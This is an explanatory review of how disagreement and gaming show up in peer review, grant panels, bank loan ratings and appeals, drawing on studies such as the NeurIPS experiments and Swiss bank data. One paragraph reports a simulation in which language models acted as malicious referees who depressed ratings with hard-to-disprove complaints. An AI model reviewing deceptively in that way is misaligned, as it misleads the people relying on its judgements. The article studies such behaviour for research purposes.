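| Actual choices, plus rejections that could go up | 34.4% | 45.1% | 29.4% | 0.35 | 42.7% |

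As the conference becomes more lenient, the disagreement rate rises from 5.4% to 29.4%, while the share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject falls from 88.8% to 42.7%. Someone could quote the disagreement rate to argue that leniency makes reviewing less reliable, or the share to argue the opposite. The share is the disagreement rate divided by 2a, which simplifies to (1 − κ)(1 − a).

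In the table, kappa is about the same in the last two rows but falls to 0.08 when the conference picks only talks. The committees chose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, from papers that were nearly all good. The fixed-kappa formula therefore works fairly well for modest changes in the acceptance rate but poorly when very few papers are selected.

Base rates also explain part of the common finding that reviewers agree more about bad work than about good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. When two committees judged the same papers at NeurIPS 2021, one agreed with about 85% of the other's rejections and 49% of its acceptances. But committees choosing at random would have agreed on 77% of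 rejections and 23% of acceptances, because most papers are rejected.

High agreement would not prove that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree and still choose badly. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their citation counts (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Scores and citations did correlate among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. In *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence concludes that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. If committees err in different ways, no single type of paper is rejected every time.

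### Journals and grants

The NeurIPS figures are not unusually bad. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). This is about half the NeurIPS value, but it measures agreement between individual reviewers, whereas NeurIPS compared whole committees. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report less agreement, so Bornmann and colleagues were suspicious of reports of high agreement.

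Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) by having 43 reviewers assess 25 grant applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the proposed research. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), one member of the team said that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

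Discussion made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017) presented results from the same project using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Before discussion, alpha for individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, because the members of each panel had converged on a score that another panel would not have reached. A bank should expect something similar when its credit officers talk to loan officers before deciding. Overrides may become rarer without the ratings becoming more reproducible.

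The NIH result comes from applications that had all been funded, some at once and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers were therefore comparing good work with very good work. Chance-corrected measures such as kappa and alpha remove the effect of the acceptance rate, but they still tend to be low when cases are so alike. The variances from NeurIPS 2014 show how much this similarity can matter. After correction for strictness, the reliability of a single score, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences between papers, was 0.50. If the variance in paper quality had been a quarter as large, the same reviewers would have had a reliability of 0.32/(0.32 + 1.27), or 0.20.

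*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of the subject, covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. At one funder, the Foundation Dam, reviewers strayed least from the average score for an application (0.54 points), yet the reliability of a single review was also the lowest of the four (0.18). This happened because Dam's scores were bunched closely together. Reviewers who give nearly everything a 5 will seldom disagree by much, but their scores will be little help in telling which application is better.

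The same effect may explain an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of European research proposals, even before they met to discuss them, and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain this.

Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for the sources of disagreement, using the 89,284 reviews with complete data. Lasting differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and adjusting every reviewer's scores for strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. The application itself accounted for 24.1%. Another 55.2% was unexplained, and much of that presumably came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. In grant review, replacing strict checkers with lenient ones would therefore usually make little difference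 to the disagreement rate.

Expert reviewers disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Experts may notice more points on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Either way, a funder's disagreement rate might rise if it switched to better-qualified reviewers.

Hesselberg and colleagues attribute most disagreement to ambiguity in the applications and ordinary variability in human judgement. That is plausible, but their data cannot exclude gaming. A reviewer who is fair to everyone except a close rival has no lasting tendency to be harsh, so the unfair review would be counted in the 55.2%, along with sincere differences of opinion.

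### When referees compete

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) tested whether competition makes referees unfair by creating a competition in a laboratory. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, each participant also scored three pictures by others from 0 to 10. The reviewing was anonymous in both directions. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for the people who drew them.

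The experiment varied how artists were paid. In one version, every picture on display earned a fixed amount, so nobody lost anything when someone else succeeded. In the other, the successful artists shared the reward, so a reviewer who had submitted to the same exhibition as the artist under review was competing directly with them. Agreement between reviewers fell in the competitive version, and *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, a first-hand account in The Conversation by one of the team, describes a number of reviewers deliberately marking down their competitors.

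The team recruited 620 people online as outside raters, who gave the pictures 23,627 ratings. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative but did not significantly increase their creativity on average. Reviewers rejected more pictures under competition. This kept out some weak pictures, but many of the additional rejections were of good work, so the pictures on display were no better.

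The drop in agreement alone does not establish gaming. Competition could also have increased honest disagreement, since more varied and innovative pictures may well be harder to judge. The better evidence is that reviewers marked down people whose success would cost the reviewers money. This is like comparing Medicare diagnoses that raise an insurer's payment with those that do not, except that here the experimenters controlled the payment.

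### A test for strategic rankings

In the art exhibition game, a selfish reviewer does best by giving every picture the lowest possible score. Balietti and colleagues could detect this by comparing the scores of reviewers who had something to gain with those of reviewers who did not. A referee who manipulated scores more carefully would be harder to catch. Suppose a referee honestly thinks that four papers deserve 8, 7, 4 and 3, but gives them 3, 4, 7 and 8. The strong papers lose and the weak ones gain, but the distribution of the referee's scores stays the same, so checking it alone would not reveal the manipulation.

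Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, designed a test for settings where people submit work and also rank some of each other's submissions, as students do when they grade their classmates. The organisers combine the rankings into a final order, for example by adding up the places each work received. Every ranking of four works uses the places from 1 to 4, so the distribution of places within a ranking reveals nothing.

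The test relies on the organisers knowing which reviewer submitted which work. An honest reviewer judges others' work without considering how it compares with their own, whereas a strategic reviewer considers this because ranking a close rival lower may lift their own work in the final order. The null hypothesis is therefore that every reviewer's ranking is statistically independent of the work that reviewer submitted. The alternative is that at least one reviewer's ranking depends on it.

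We can expect an honest reviewer's ranking to be independent of their own submission only if organisers assign the works at random. If organisers instead gave each reviewer works on the reviewer's own topic, the submission would influence which works the reviewer ranked, so the ranking could depend on the submission even if the reviewer ranked honestly.

The test has five steps:

1. Find the position of each reviewer's own work in the final order, given the ranking that the reviewer actually returned.
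2. Calculate the average position that it would have had if the reviewer had ranked the assigned works at random, and subtract this from the actual position. Since first place is position 1, a negative result means that the reviewer's ranking helped their own work.
3. Add up the results for all reviewers to get a total, τ.
4. Shuffle the authorship, so that each reviewer is treated as the author of some other work that they did not review, and calculate the total again. Repeat this many times.
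5. Reject the null hypothesis if τ is unusually low compared with the shuffled totals. With 100 shuffles and a 5% significance level, it must be below the sixth lowest.

Comparing rankings with random ones, as step 2 does, isn't enough, because an honest ranking isn't random and may happen to help or harm the reviewer's own work. Step 4 deals with this. If reviewers ignore their own submissions, their rankings should help their own work no more than they help other works they might have written. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of a false alarm is at most the chosen significance level, whatever rule the organisers use to combine the rankings.

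The proof assumes that a reviewer's honest tastes are unrelated to their own work, which may not hold in real science. A researcher who has spent ten years on one method may sincerely think less of a competing method. Their ranking would then depend on their own work without any attempt to cheat, and the test might count this as strategy. Stelmakh and colleagues examined a milder problem, in which reviewers who produce better work are also more accurate judges, and the false alarm rate in their simulations stayed below 5%.

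To see how much manipulation the test would catch, Stelmakh and colleagues recruited 55 students from a graduate course and told them to try to improve their own position. Each student played one of 20 contestants, whose known values ran from 1 to 20, and ranked four of the others. In the first four rounds the opponents were computer players that ranked honestly, and in the fifth the students played against each other. The researchers then drew 20 students at random to fill the 20 places, ran the test at the 5% level, and repeated this 1,000 times. To work out how much each reviewer had gained, one version of the test replaced the other reviewers' rankings with impartial ones, while a second version used only the players' own rankings.

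| Share of trials in which the test detected manipulation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without impartial rankings | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

With impartial rankings, detection improved as the students got better at the game. In round 1, half of them reversed the true order, which on average gained them nothing, and the test detects only manipulation that works. By round 4, nearly all of those whose strategy could be identified were putting their closest rivals last. The poor result in round 5 seems to have been due to an unlucky assignment of contestants, since the test did much better when Stelmakh and colleagues simulated that round with 1,000 other assignments.

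The second row is more worrying for anyone who has no impartial judges. In round 4 everyone was manipulating, but the test detected it in only 1% of trials. It measured each student's gain against the other students' rankings, which were also manipulated, and a trick that works against honest opponents may not work against dishonest ones. The bank in the earlier example needed blind re-review for much the same reason. If most people in a system are gaming it, their own decisions are a poor standard for detecting gaming. In simulations, the test still worked well when the impartial rankings contained a good deal of random error.

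A positive result applies to the group and can't show that any particular reviewer acted strategically. The test adds up small advantages across all reviewers, and any one of them could easily come from an honest ranking. A reviewer who ranks four works can return only 24 orders, and some honest orders will happen to favour the reviewer's own submission. Stelmakh and colleagues consider the group-level result a benefit because it puts no pressure on individuals. They also warn against running the test on hand-picked subgroups, which could lead to discriminatory claims.

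If the result is positive, organisers can adopt an impartial procedure, in which a reviewer's ranking has no effect on the position of their own work. This removes the motive to rank strategically but may reduce accuracy, because such procedures use the reviews less efficiently and reviewers may put in less effort. Impartiality alone is also not enough, since, as *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) points out, a conference could achieve it by giving every paper a fixed, arbitrary evaluation.

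### Collusion between authors and referees

Referees may also cheat on behalf of someone else. Many conferences let referees bid for the papers they want to review. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a computer science conference where investigators found that authors and committee members had colluded to be assigned each other's papers and get them accepted. It also describes "torpedo reviewing", in which a referee seeks out a paper to block it. The test by Stelmakh and colleagues is not designed for either kind of cheating, since the referee's own submission need not be involved.

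*CABAL* (2026) simulates a conference with a ring of colluding reviewers. Ring members scored a paper they wanted to help about two points higher than the honest reviewers of the same paper did. The collusion raised such a paper's average over three reviews by about 0.9 points.

Such a gap might not attract much attention. In the model of NeurIPS 2014 scores, the difference between one honest reviewer's score and the average of two others has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so roughly one honest reviewer in eleven would score a paper two or more points above that average. If the simulated scores are on a comparable scale, a colluding reviewer would look like an honest one who liked the paper more than the others did.

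The overall disagreement rate is even less informative. Suppose collusion affected 1% of the papers at a conference like NeurIPS 2021, and in every case made two committees disagree when they would otherwise have agreed. The disagreement rate would rise from 23% to 24%. With 882 duplicated papers, the margin of error is almost three points either way, so even the larger NeurIPS experiment would probably have missed this increase. And if every referee on a committee belongs to the collusion ring, the committee has no honest referee to disagree with the others.

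Honest referees can also lower their ratings when malicious ones are present. *AgentReview* (2024) simulated peer review with language models as referees. As the number of malicious referees rose from zero to three, the average rating fell from 5.11 to 3.35. With one malicious referee, the normal referees' ratings fell by 0.14, and with two they fell by 0.10. These shifts are small, but they narrow the visible gap between honest and dishonest reviews. The malicious referees also complained nearly three times as often as the others about a lack of novelty, a criticism that is hard to disprove.

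Since collusion is so hard to recognise afterwards, Jecmen and colleagues try to make it less useful. Conferences normally use an algorithm to match papers with the most suitable reviewers, and someone who knows how it works may be able to influence the result. In their version, the organisers set a maximum probability that each reviewer will be matched with each paper, and the algorithm finds the best random assignment within those limits. On data from a 2018 machine learning conference, capping every probability at 50% still achieved 90.8% of the best possible match between papers and expertise.

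The organisers do not have to know who is colluding or why. They can also keep close associates, such as colleagues at the same university, from reviewing the same paper. With three reviewers per paper, a single dishonest reviewer can usually be outvoted, but two can outvote the third. The lottery might also help detect cheating. If it sometimes gives a paper to a reviewer who was eager to have it and sometimes to another suitable reviewer, organisers could compare the two sets of scores over many papers. As with the Stelmakh test, a large difference would justify a closer look at how the conference handles bids, but would not show which reviewers had cheated.

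## What happened in banks where one officer checks another?

Unlike a conference, which can send one paper to two committees, a bank rarely pays for two independent ratings of the same borrower. Researchers who suspected loan officers of gaming their ratings have therefore had to look for other evidence, for example by comparing ratings that a colleague would review with ratings that nobody would. They found a good deal of inflation, often where counting overrides would have missed it.

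### The four-eyes rule

Bankers call the requirement for a second person's approval the four-eyes principle. At the Swiss banks studied by Brown and colleagues, credit officers check many of the loan officers' ratings. The rating model combines a quantitative score, based on a firm's accounts, age and repayment history, with a qualitative score, based on the loan officer's answers to the seven questions. The result is the calculated rating. The proposed rating is the calculated rating after any override by the loan officer.

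A loan officer who wants a better rating for a client can therefore override the model or answer the questions generously. An override is visible in the file, but a generous answer, such as "above average" for the quality of a firm's management, looks like any other opinion. Generous answers don't change the calculated rating if the firm's quantitative score is below 0.75 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and they have a strong effect only above 0.875.

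### Ratings that a colleague will check

Brown and colleagues studied 10,568 ratings that 580 loan officers gave to 3,661 firms between 2006 and 2013. About 77% of the ratings needed approval, and the officers could tell in advance which ones. To measure an officer's influence, Brown and colleagues compared each proposed rating with the one the model would have produced if the officer had answered "average" to every question and made no override.

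Loan officers raised ratings by 0.28 notches on average when a credit officer had to approve them, and by 0.06 when nobody did. The gap was 0.20 notches after adjusting for differences between clients and between officers, equivalent to one in five checked ratings being a notch higher than without the check.

This barely showed in the override rate. Loan officers overrode the model in about 18% of cases, and in the full sample they did so at about the same rate whether or not another officer checked their work.

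Credit officers responded mainly to overrides. They removed an average of 0.17 notches for every notch a loan officer added by override, which Brown and colleagues describe as reversing one override in six. They removed 0.01 notches, an amount indistinguishable from zero, for every notch added through generous answers. They were also no stricter with habitually generous loan officers than with the rest.

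Experienced loan officers behaved as if they knew this. The table shows how many notches officers added to a proposal because it needed approval, comparing officers with fewer past ratings to those with more.

| Notches added when a rating needs approval | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Through answers to the questions | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| Through overrides | 0.160 | 0.072 |
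| Total | 0.205 | 0.201 |

A bank that monitored only overrides would have thought its officers became more honest with practice, although they inflated ratings as much as before. Some of the contrast may come from differences between officers, since the first column covers all 580 but the second covers only the 126 who had done enough ratings.

### Was the check the cause?

Banks don't choose at random which ratings to check. At some banks, an override automatically sends the rating to a credit officer, so the override causes the check. Brown and colleagues left out six banks for this reason. In the remaining sample, firms whose ratings needed approval were larger than the others, but the two groups had almost identical quantitative scores.

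A loan officer's rank also helps determine whether a rating needs approval, so the 0.20 notches might reflect seniority. Brown and colleagues therefore compared Bank E, which checked nearly every rating, with Banks D and F, which checked almost none. The gap was 0.24 notches, and overrides were about six percentage points more common at Bank E. But this compares only one bank with two others. If Bank E also paid larger bonuses for lending, the effect of the bonuses would look like an effect of the check.

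Only Bank B had plenty of ratings of both kinds, 2,192 with a check and 757 without. Its gap was 0.09 notches with a standard error of 0.08, so it could be due to chance. When Brown and colleagues stopped adjusting for the loan officers' experience and gender, the gap grew to 0.16 and became statistically significant. They point out that experience and the need for approval were closely linked at Bank B, so their effects are hard to separate. But this also means the larger gap may partly reflect experience. The margin of error around 0.09 includes both zero and 0.20, so the Bank B result neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

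If the check did cause the higher proposals, the motive could still be innocent. A loan officer who knows that a colleague will read the file may give the client the benefit of the doubt and rely on the colleague to spot any problem. But that wouldn't explain why experienced officers preferred the method that credit officers seldom corrected, and this preference is the best evidence of gaming in the study.

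For two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could link 3,889 ratings to 161 later defaults. Firms that loan officers had rated more generously defaulted less often than others with similar accounts, so the generosity reflected real information about the clients. This held equally for checked and unchecked ratings. The credit officers' corrections had no measurable relation to default and apparently added no information.

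Neither result shows whether the ratings were honest. If every loan officer added half a notch to every rating, the ratings would still rank clients correctly but would all be too high. The corrections may also have been more accurate than they look. A lower rating can lead a bank to demand more collateral or faster repayment, which may have prevented defaults that would have shown the credit officer was right.

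### Inflation that everyone expects

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) explains how one person can routinely inflate reports and another can routinely correct for it, so that nobody is deceived. In the model, a sender knows the truth and wants a receiver to believe something better. Lying has drawbacks for the sender, such as the risk of a penalty or the effort of falsifying figures, and these grow with the size of the lie.

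A simplified version with squared losses shows how the routine works. Suppose that a client's true rating is t and the loan officer would like the final rating to be b notches higher. The credit officer wants the final rating to be t, but expects every proposal to be c notches too high and therefore subtracts c. If the loan officer proposes m, the final rating is m − c, and the loan officer's loss is

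(m − c − t − b)² + k(m − t)².

The first term is the loss from a final rating other than the one the officer wants. The second is the cost of lying, and k measures how heavy that cost is. The loss is smallest when

(m − c − t − b) + k(m − t) = 0.

If the credit officer's expectation is correct, m = t + c. Substituting this gives

c = b/k.

With b = 1 and k = 4, the loan officer adds a quarter of a notch, the credit officer removes it, and the final rating is correct. The loan officer gains nothing from the lie but would lose by being honest, because a proposal of t would lead to a final rating of t − ¼. Kartik likewise concludes from the full model that the receiver is not systematically deceived, but that a sender who told the truth would seem worse than they are.

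The simplified version leaves out the upper limit of a rating scale. Kartik proves that when there is a highest possible claim, some senders with different true values near the top will make the same claim, however much they lose by lying. At a Swiss bank, a proposed 8 might therefore be either a true 8 or an inflated 7.

If a bank has settled into this routine, its correction rate may stay high and steady for years while every loan officer inflates. A larger bonus for lending would raise b, which would increase both the inflation and the corrections. Credit officers who are used to inflation would also mark down an honest newcomer's proposals, and those corrections would look the same as the others in the statistics.

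The Swiss evidence only partly fits the theory. Loan officers did not change their behaviour after a correction, and Brown and colleagues infer that the officers had expected to be corrected, though an officer who sincerely disagreed with the credit officer might also carry on as before. However, credit officers lowered the ratings they reviewed by only 0.12 notches on average, less than the estimated inflation of 0.20, and they hardly discounted generous answers. In Kartik's model, they would have discounted those answers too.

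### Repeated attempts at a cut-off

Gaming can happen even when a bank forbids overrides. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank that used only a computer score to decide who got consumer loans. The score ran from 1 (best) to 24, and the system rejected anyone who scored worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the client's data and request a new score. Their bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether clients repaid.

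The bank's official records kept only the last attempt for each application. One little-used risk management system kept every attempt, and most loan officers did not know about it. It held 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

In one case, a client with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900 applied for €4,000 and scored 12, one grade worse than the cut-off of 11. The loan officer raised the income to €1,950, cut the debts to €10,000 and got an 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again, so the officer put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

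In January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. Applications that first scored 12 now failed, and officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts on each. The number of attempts hardly changed for scores of 1 to 11, which passed under either rule. Officers mostly made fewer attempts for scores of 15 or worse, which were now further from passing. The financial crisis may have changed the bank's applicants around the same time, but it is hard to see why that would have increased attempts only for scores between the old and new cut-offs.

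An honest officer may look for typing errors when the computer rejects a good client, so extra attempts don't prove manipulation. But if the new figures were true, loans with the same final score should carry about the same risk however many attempts they took. To test this, Berg and colleagues compared how many loans defaulted within a year.

| Final score | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
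|---|---|---|
| 14 (the cut-off until December 2008) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 11 (the cut-off from January 2009) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The difference was close to zero for ratings two or three grades better than the cut-off. Defaults were also more common when officers made the attempts in quick succession and when they had lowered a client's recorded debts or expenses. An officer can lower these by leaving something out, but would need documents to add income or assets. The errors were concentrated where they earned somebody money, as with the Medicare diagnoses that affect payment.

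*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. This timing also suggests gaming, since a seasonal change in applicants could explain it only if the change mainly affected officers with poor results. The manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by an estimated 1.5 percentage points.

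Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) found a similar pattern at a bank that switched loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the default rate rose by 28%, and loans issued at the end of the month were more likely to perform badly.

### Before a colleague takes over

A bank can also have one officer check another by making them swap clients. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy limited officers to three years with each corporate client. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and graded its risk every month, from 1 (lowest) to 5. Reporting that a client was in trouble therefore cast doubt on the officer's own lending recommendations.

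Hertzberg and colleagues compared these grades with those other banks gave the same firms, using data from a public credit register. During the first two years of a relationship, the officers' grades became more optimistic than the other banks' grades and worse at predicting default. By the end of the second year, firms graded 2 were no more likely to default than firms graded 1, after adjusting for the other banks' grades. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, firms graded 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

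The bank's computer-generated grade, based only on verifiable information, showed no unusual pattern in the third year, so the firms themselves don't seem to have changed. The prospect of a successor was apparently enough to improve the officers' grades, since they improved even in relationships that continued past the three-year limit.

The officers' careers suggest a motive. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the reduction was two to four times as large. A new officer who downgraded a firm in the first six months faced no penalty.

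The number of downgrades alone is easy to misread. Downgrades rose in the third year because officers had stopped hiding bad news, not because their clients had suddenly declined. Downgrades were also ten times as likely in the third year as after a handover, so successors had little left to expose. Disagreement between an officer and a successor can be rare because the successor is an effective check.

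### Several banks, one loan

Some loans are so large that several banks share them, and each bank makes its own estimate of the risk that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the estimates that different American and foreign banks reported to US regulators for the same loan on the same date. Differences in the loans themselves therefore could not explain the gaps between the estimates.

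The banks had a reason to report low risk. Under international rules, some banks may use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. A lower estimate reduces the requirement, which is most valuable to a bank that is short of capital.

An earlier version of the study, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), used data from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. It compared each bank's risk estimate with the median estimate for the same loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The difference in the estimated probability of default could reach one percentage point, which is large given that the typical loan had an estimated probability of 0.7%.

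Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time and still found a link between a bank's capital and its risk estimates. Banks with little capital might be less cautious and sincerely see less risk, but this comparison removes any lasting difference in attitude. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

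They also looked at the interest rates banks charged. If a bank believed its own estimates, those estimates should help explain its rates. They explained less at banks with little capital than at other banks, which suggests that the banks with little capital set rates using information they left out of their reports. No single test rules out honest optimism, but optimism would not obviously produce all of these results.

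### Examinations chosen partly at random

*Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage* (Gaul, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used records from the same US programme, which grades shared loans from 1 (pass) to 5 (loss). Between 1994 and 2021, the average grade of a loan worsened by about 0.07 a year.

In Gaul and colleagues' model, a loan moves between the five grades with fixed probabilities. The share of loans in each grade eventually stops changing, and so does the average grade. If the average keeps getting worse, the first grades must have been better than the long-run average. They call this ratings inflation.

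The drift was faster for loans with high interest rates, so the banks had charged for a risk that their grades did not fully reflect. It was also faster where borrowers had used more of their available credit. Grades worsened by about 0.02 a year for unused credit lines and by 0.11 for fully used ones, where a downgrade would have cost the bank more.

Gaul and colleagues warn that predictable drift "may not necessarily reflect strategic motives". One innocent explanation is that banks mostly lend to firms that are healthy at the time, so most new loans deserve the best grade and can only keep it or be downgraded. Some drift would therefore occur even if every grade were honest.

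The stronger evidence comes from government examiners, who reviewed some of the loans and could change their grades. From 2007 to 2015, their programme selected some loans deliberately and others at random. The chance of random selection depended on a loan's size, its previous grade and the type of lender, so selection was random only among comparable loans. Banks had to submit their own grades before they knew which loans the examiners would review. Gaul and colleagues compared how much banks had already changed the grades of the randomly selected loans and of other loans, and found no difference.

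The examiners lowered grades. Gaul and colleagues estimate that examinations made grades 41.8% more timely, meaning quicker to reflect a loan's risk. Banks with more examined loans in an industry also later downgraded loans in that industry that the examiners had not reviewed. This effect depended on how many loans the examiners reviewed, not on how many they downgraded. Gaul and colleagues conclude that the banks were learning from the examinations and not merely reacting to the threat of a downgrade. If so, some of the original grades were too high because the banks had misjudged the risk.

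A checker's changes are a fairer measure of how good a bank's ratings were when loan officers must commit to each rating before they know whether anyone will check it. But at the Swiss banks, officers knew from the start which ratings a colleague would see.

### A check that halved defaults

The Swiss credit officers' corrections did not predict default, but a second officer may still be useful. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined about 76,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves. Riskier ones needed approval from a risk manager, who earned a fixed salary and would get the blame if too many loans defaulted.

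In May 2009 the bank extended this check to more applications. Among people borrowing 90–100% of a home's value, those with a risk grade of 6 or worse now needed approval. Berg found that only 2.54% of loans with a grade of 6 defaulted within two years, compared with 4.36% of loans with a grade of 5, even though the grade 6 loans should have been riskier. Before the change there had been no such drop between the two grades.

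Risk managers' involvement cut the odds of default by about two thirds, after adjustment for the general trend on each side of the line. A second method compared the types of loan that became subject to the check in May 2009 with types whose treatment did not change, and gave a reduction of nearly 60%.

Loan officers might have changed a client's data to avoid having a risk manager check the application. This would have left more bad loans among the unchecked ones and made the risk managers look more effective than they were. Berg used the figures that officers first entered to work out which applications should have gone to a risk manager. The estimated benefit of these checks then fell only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

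Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed, so their override rate was about 20%. But that rate partly reflected an understanding within the bank that risk managers would approve a certain share. If loan officers had started sending worse applications, the risk managers might still have felt obliged to keep the rate near 20%.

The two studies asked different questions. Berg measured how defaults changed when a bank introduced a check, including any effect from officers proposing fewer bad loans. Brown and colleagues tested whether a credit officer's change to a particular rating predicted default. The decisions also differed, since the mortgage risk managers could refuse a loan outright. Small-business lending also depends more than mortgage lending on the loan officer's personal knowledge of the client, which a colleague reading a file can't easily verify.

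### What supervisors ask for

Banking supervisors expect banks to track overrides, as the European Banking Authority's guidelines show, but the supervisors' rules mostly concern the quality of rating models. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, updated in June 2026, still has general requirements for documentation and data governance, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

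In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced general guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

When a bank tests a model, a high override rate is usually a reason to examine the model or the experts' judgement, as in Tasche's comparison with a "natural" rate. Telling whether someone is gaming requires more detailed records. The Swiss banks required a reason for every override, but accepted one as vague as "bank-specific reasons". At the bank with the consumer loans, the override rate was zero by design, and the official system deleted the failed attempts that revealed the manipulation.

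## What do appeals and escalations show when people choose what to send up?

Reviewers see only the cases that someone thought were worth appealing or escalating. The overturn rate can therefore change sharply when different people appeal, even if the quality of the original decisions stays the same.

### When an appeal is worth making

Suppose an appeal takes time and money worth c, succeeds with probability p, and is worth G to the person who brings it if it succeeds. Someone who cares only about the expected result will appeal when pG > c, or equivalently when p > c/G.

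Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants. If their cases were reviewed, 100 of them would each have an 80% chance of getting the refusal reversed, and the other 900 would each have a 10% chance. A reversal is worth $1,000 to each applicant. If an appeal costs $200, it is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 20%, so only the 100 appeal. If appeals are free, all 1,000 appeal.

| | Appeals cost $200 | Appeals are free |
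|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reversals | 80 | 170 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 17% |
| Reversals as a share of all refusals | 8% | 17% |

The lender's original decisions are identical in both columns. Free appeals help another 90 applicants but add 810 reviews that change nothing. A manager who saw only the overturn rate might think the decisions had become much more accurate, while one who saw only the number of appeals might suspect abuse.

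Some of the 900 new appellants may be gaming the process. Others may be exercising their right to appeal because they sincerely think the refusal was wrong, even though they doubt that a reviewer will agree. Both groups lose nine times out of ten, so the results do not distinguish them.

### Which disputes reach trial

Lawyers have argued about this kind of selection for decades, mostly because of *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), a study of which lawsuits go to trial when the two sides could settle instead. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews the argument and what became of it.

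In Priest and Klein's model, every dispute has a position on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins any case on one side of the standard and loses any case on the other. Neither side knows the exact position, so each estimates it with some error and works out the probability that the plaintiff will win. The case goes to trial if

P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S)/J.

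P<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's estimate of the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, and P<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's estimate of the same probability. C is the two sides' total cost of a trial, S is their total cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. If J is $100,000 and a trial costs $30,000 more than a settlement, the plaintiff's estimate must exceed the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points for the case to go to trial.

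Such a large difference is likely only in close cases. Suppose the two sides' estimates of a case's position are one standard deviation apart. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the legal standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning and the defendant estimates 16%, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations on the losing side of the standard, the estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, only cases very near the standard reach trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them whatever the law requires.

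Priest and Klein concluded that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, and that plaintiffs' success rate at trial will tend towards 50% when both sides have equal amounts at stake. They also thought that selection was too strong for anyone to infer much about the law or the quality of cases from the success rate.

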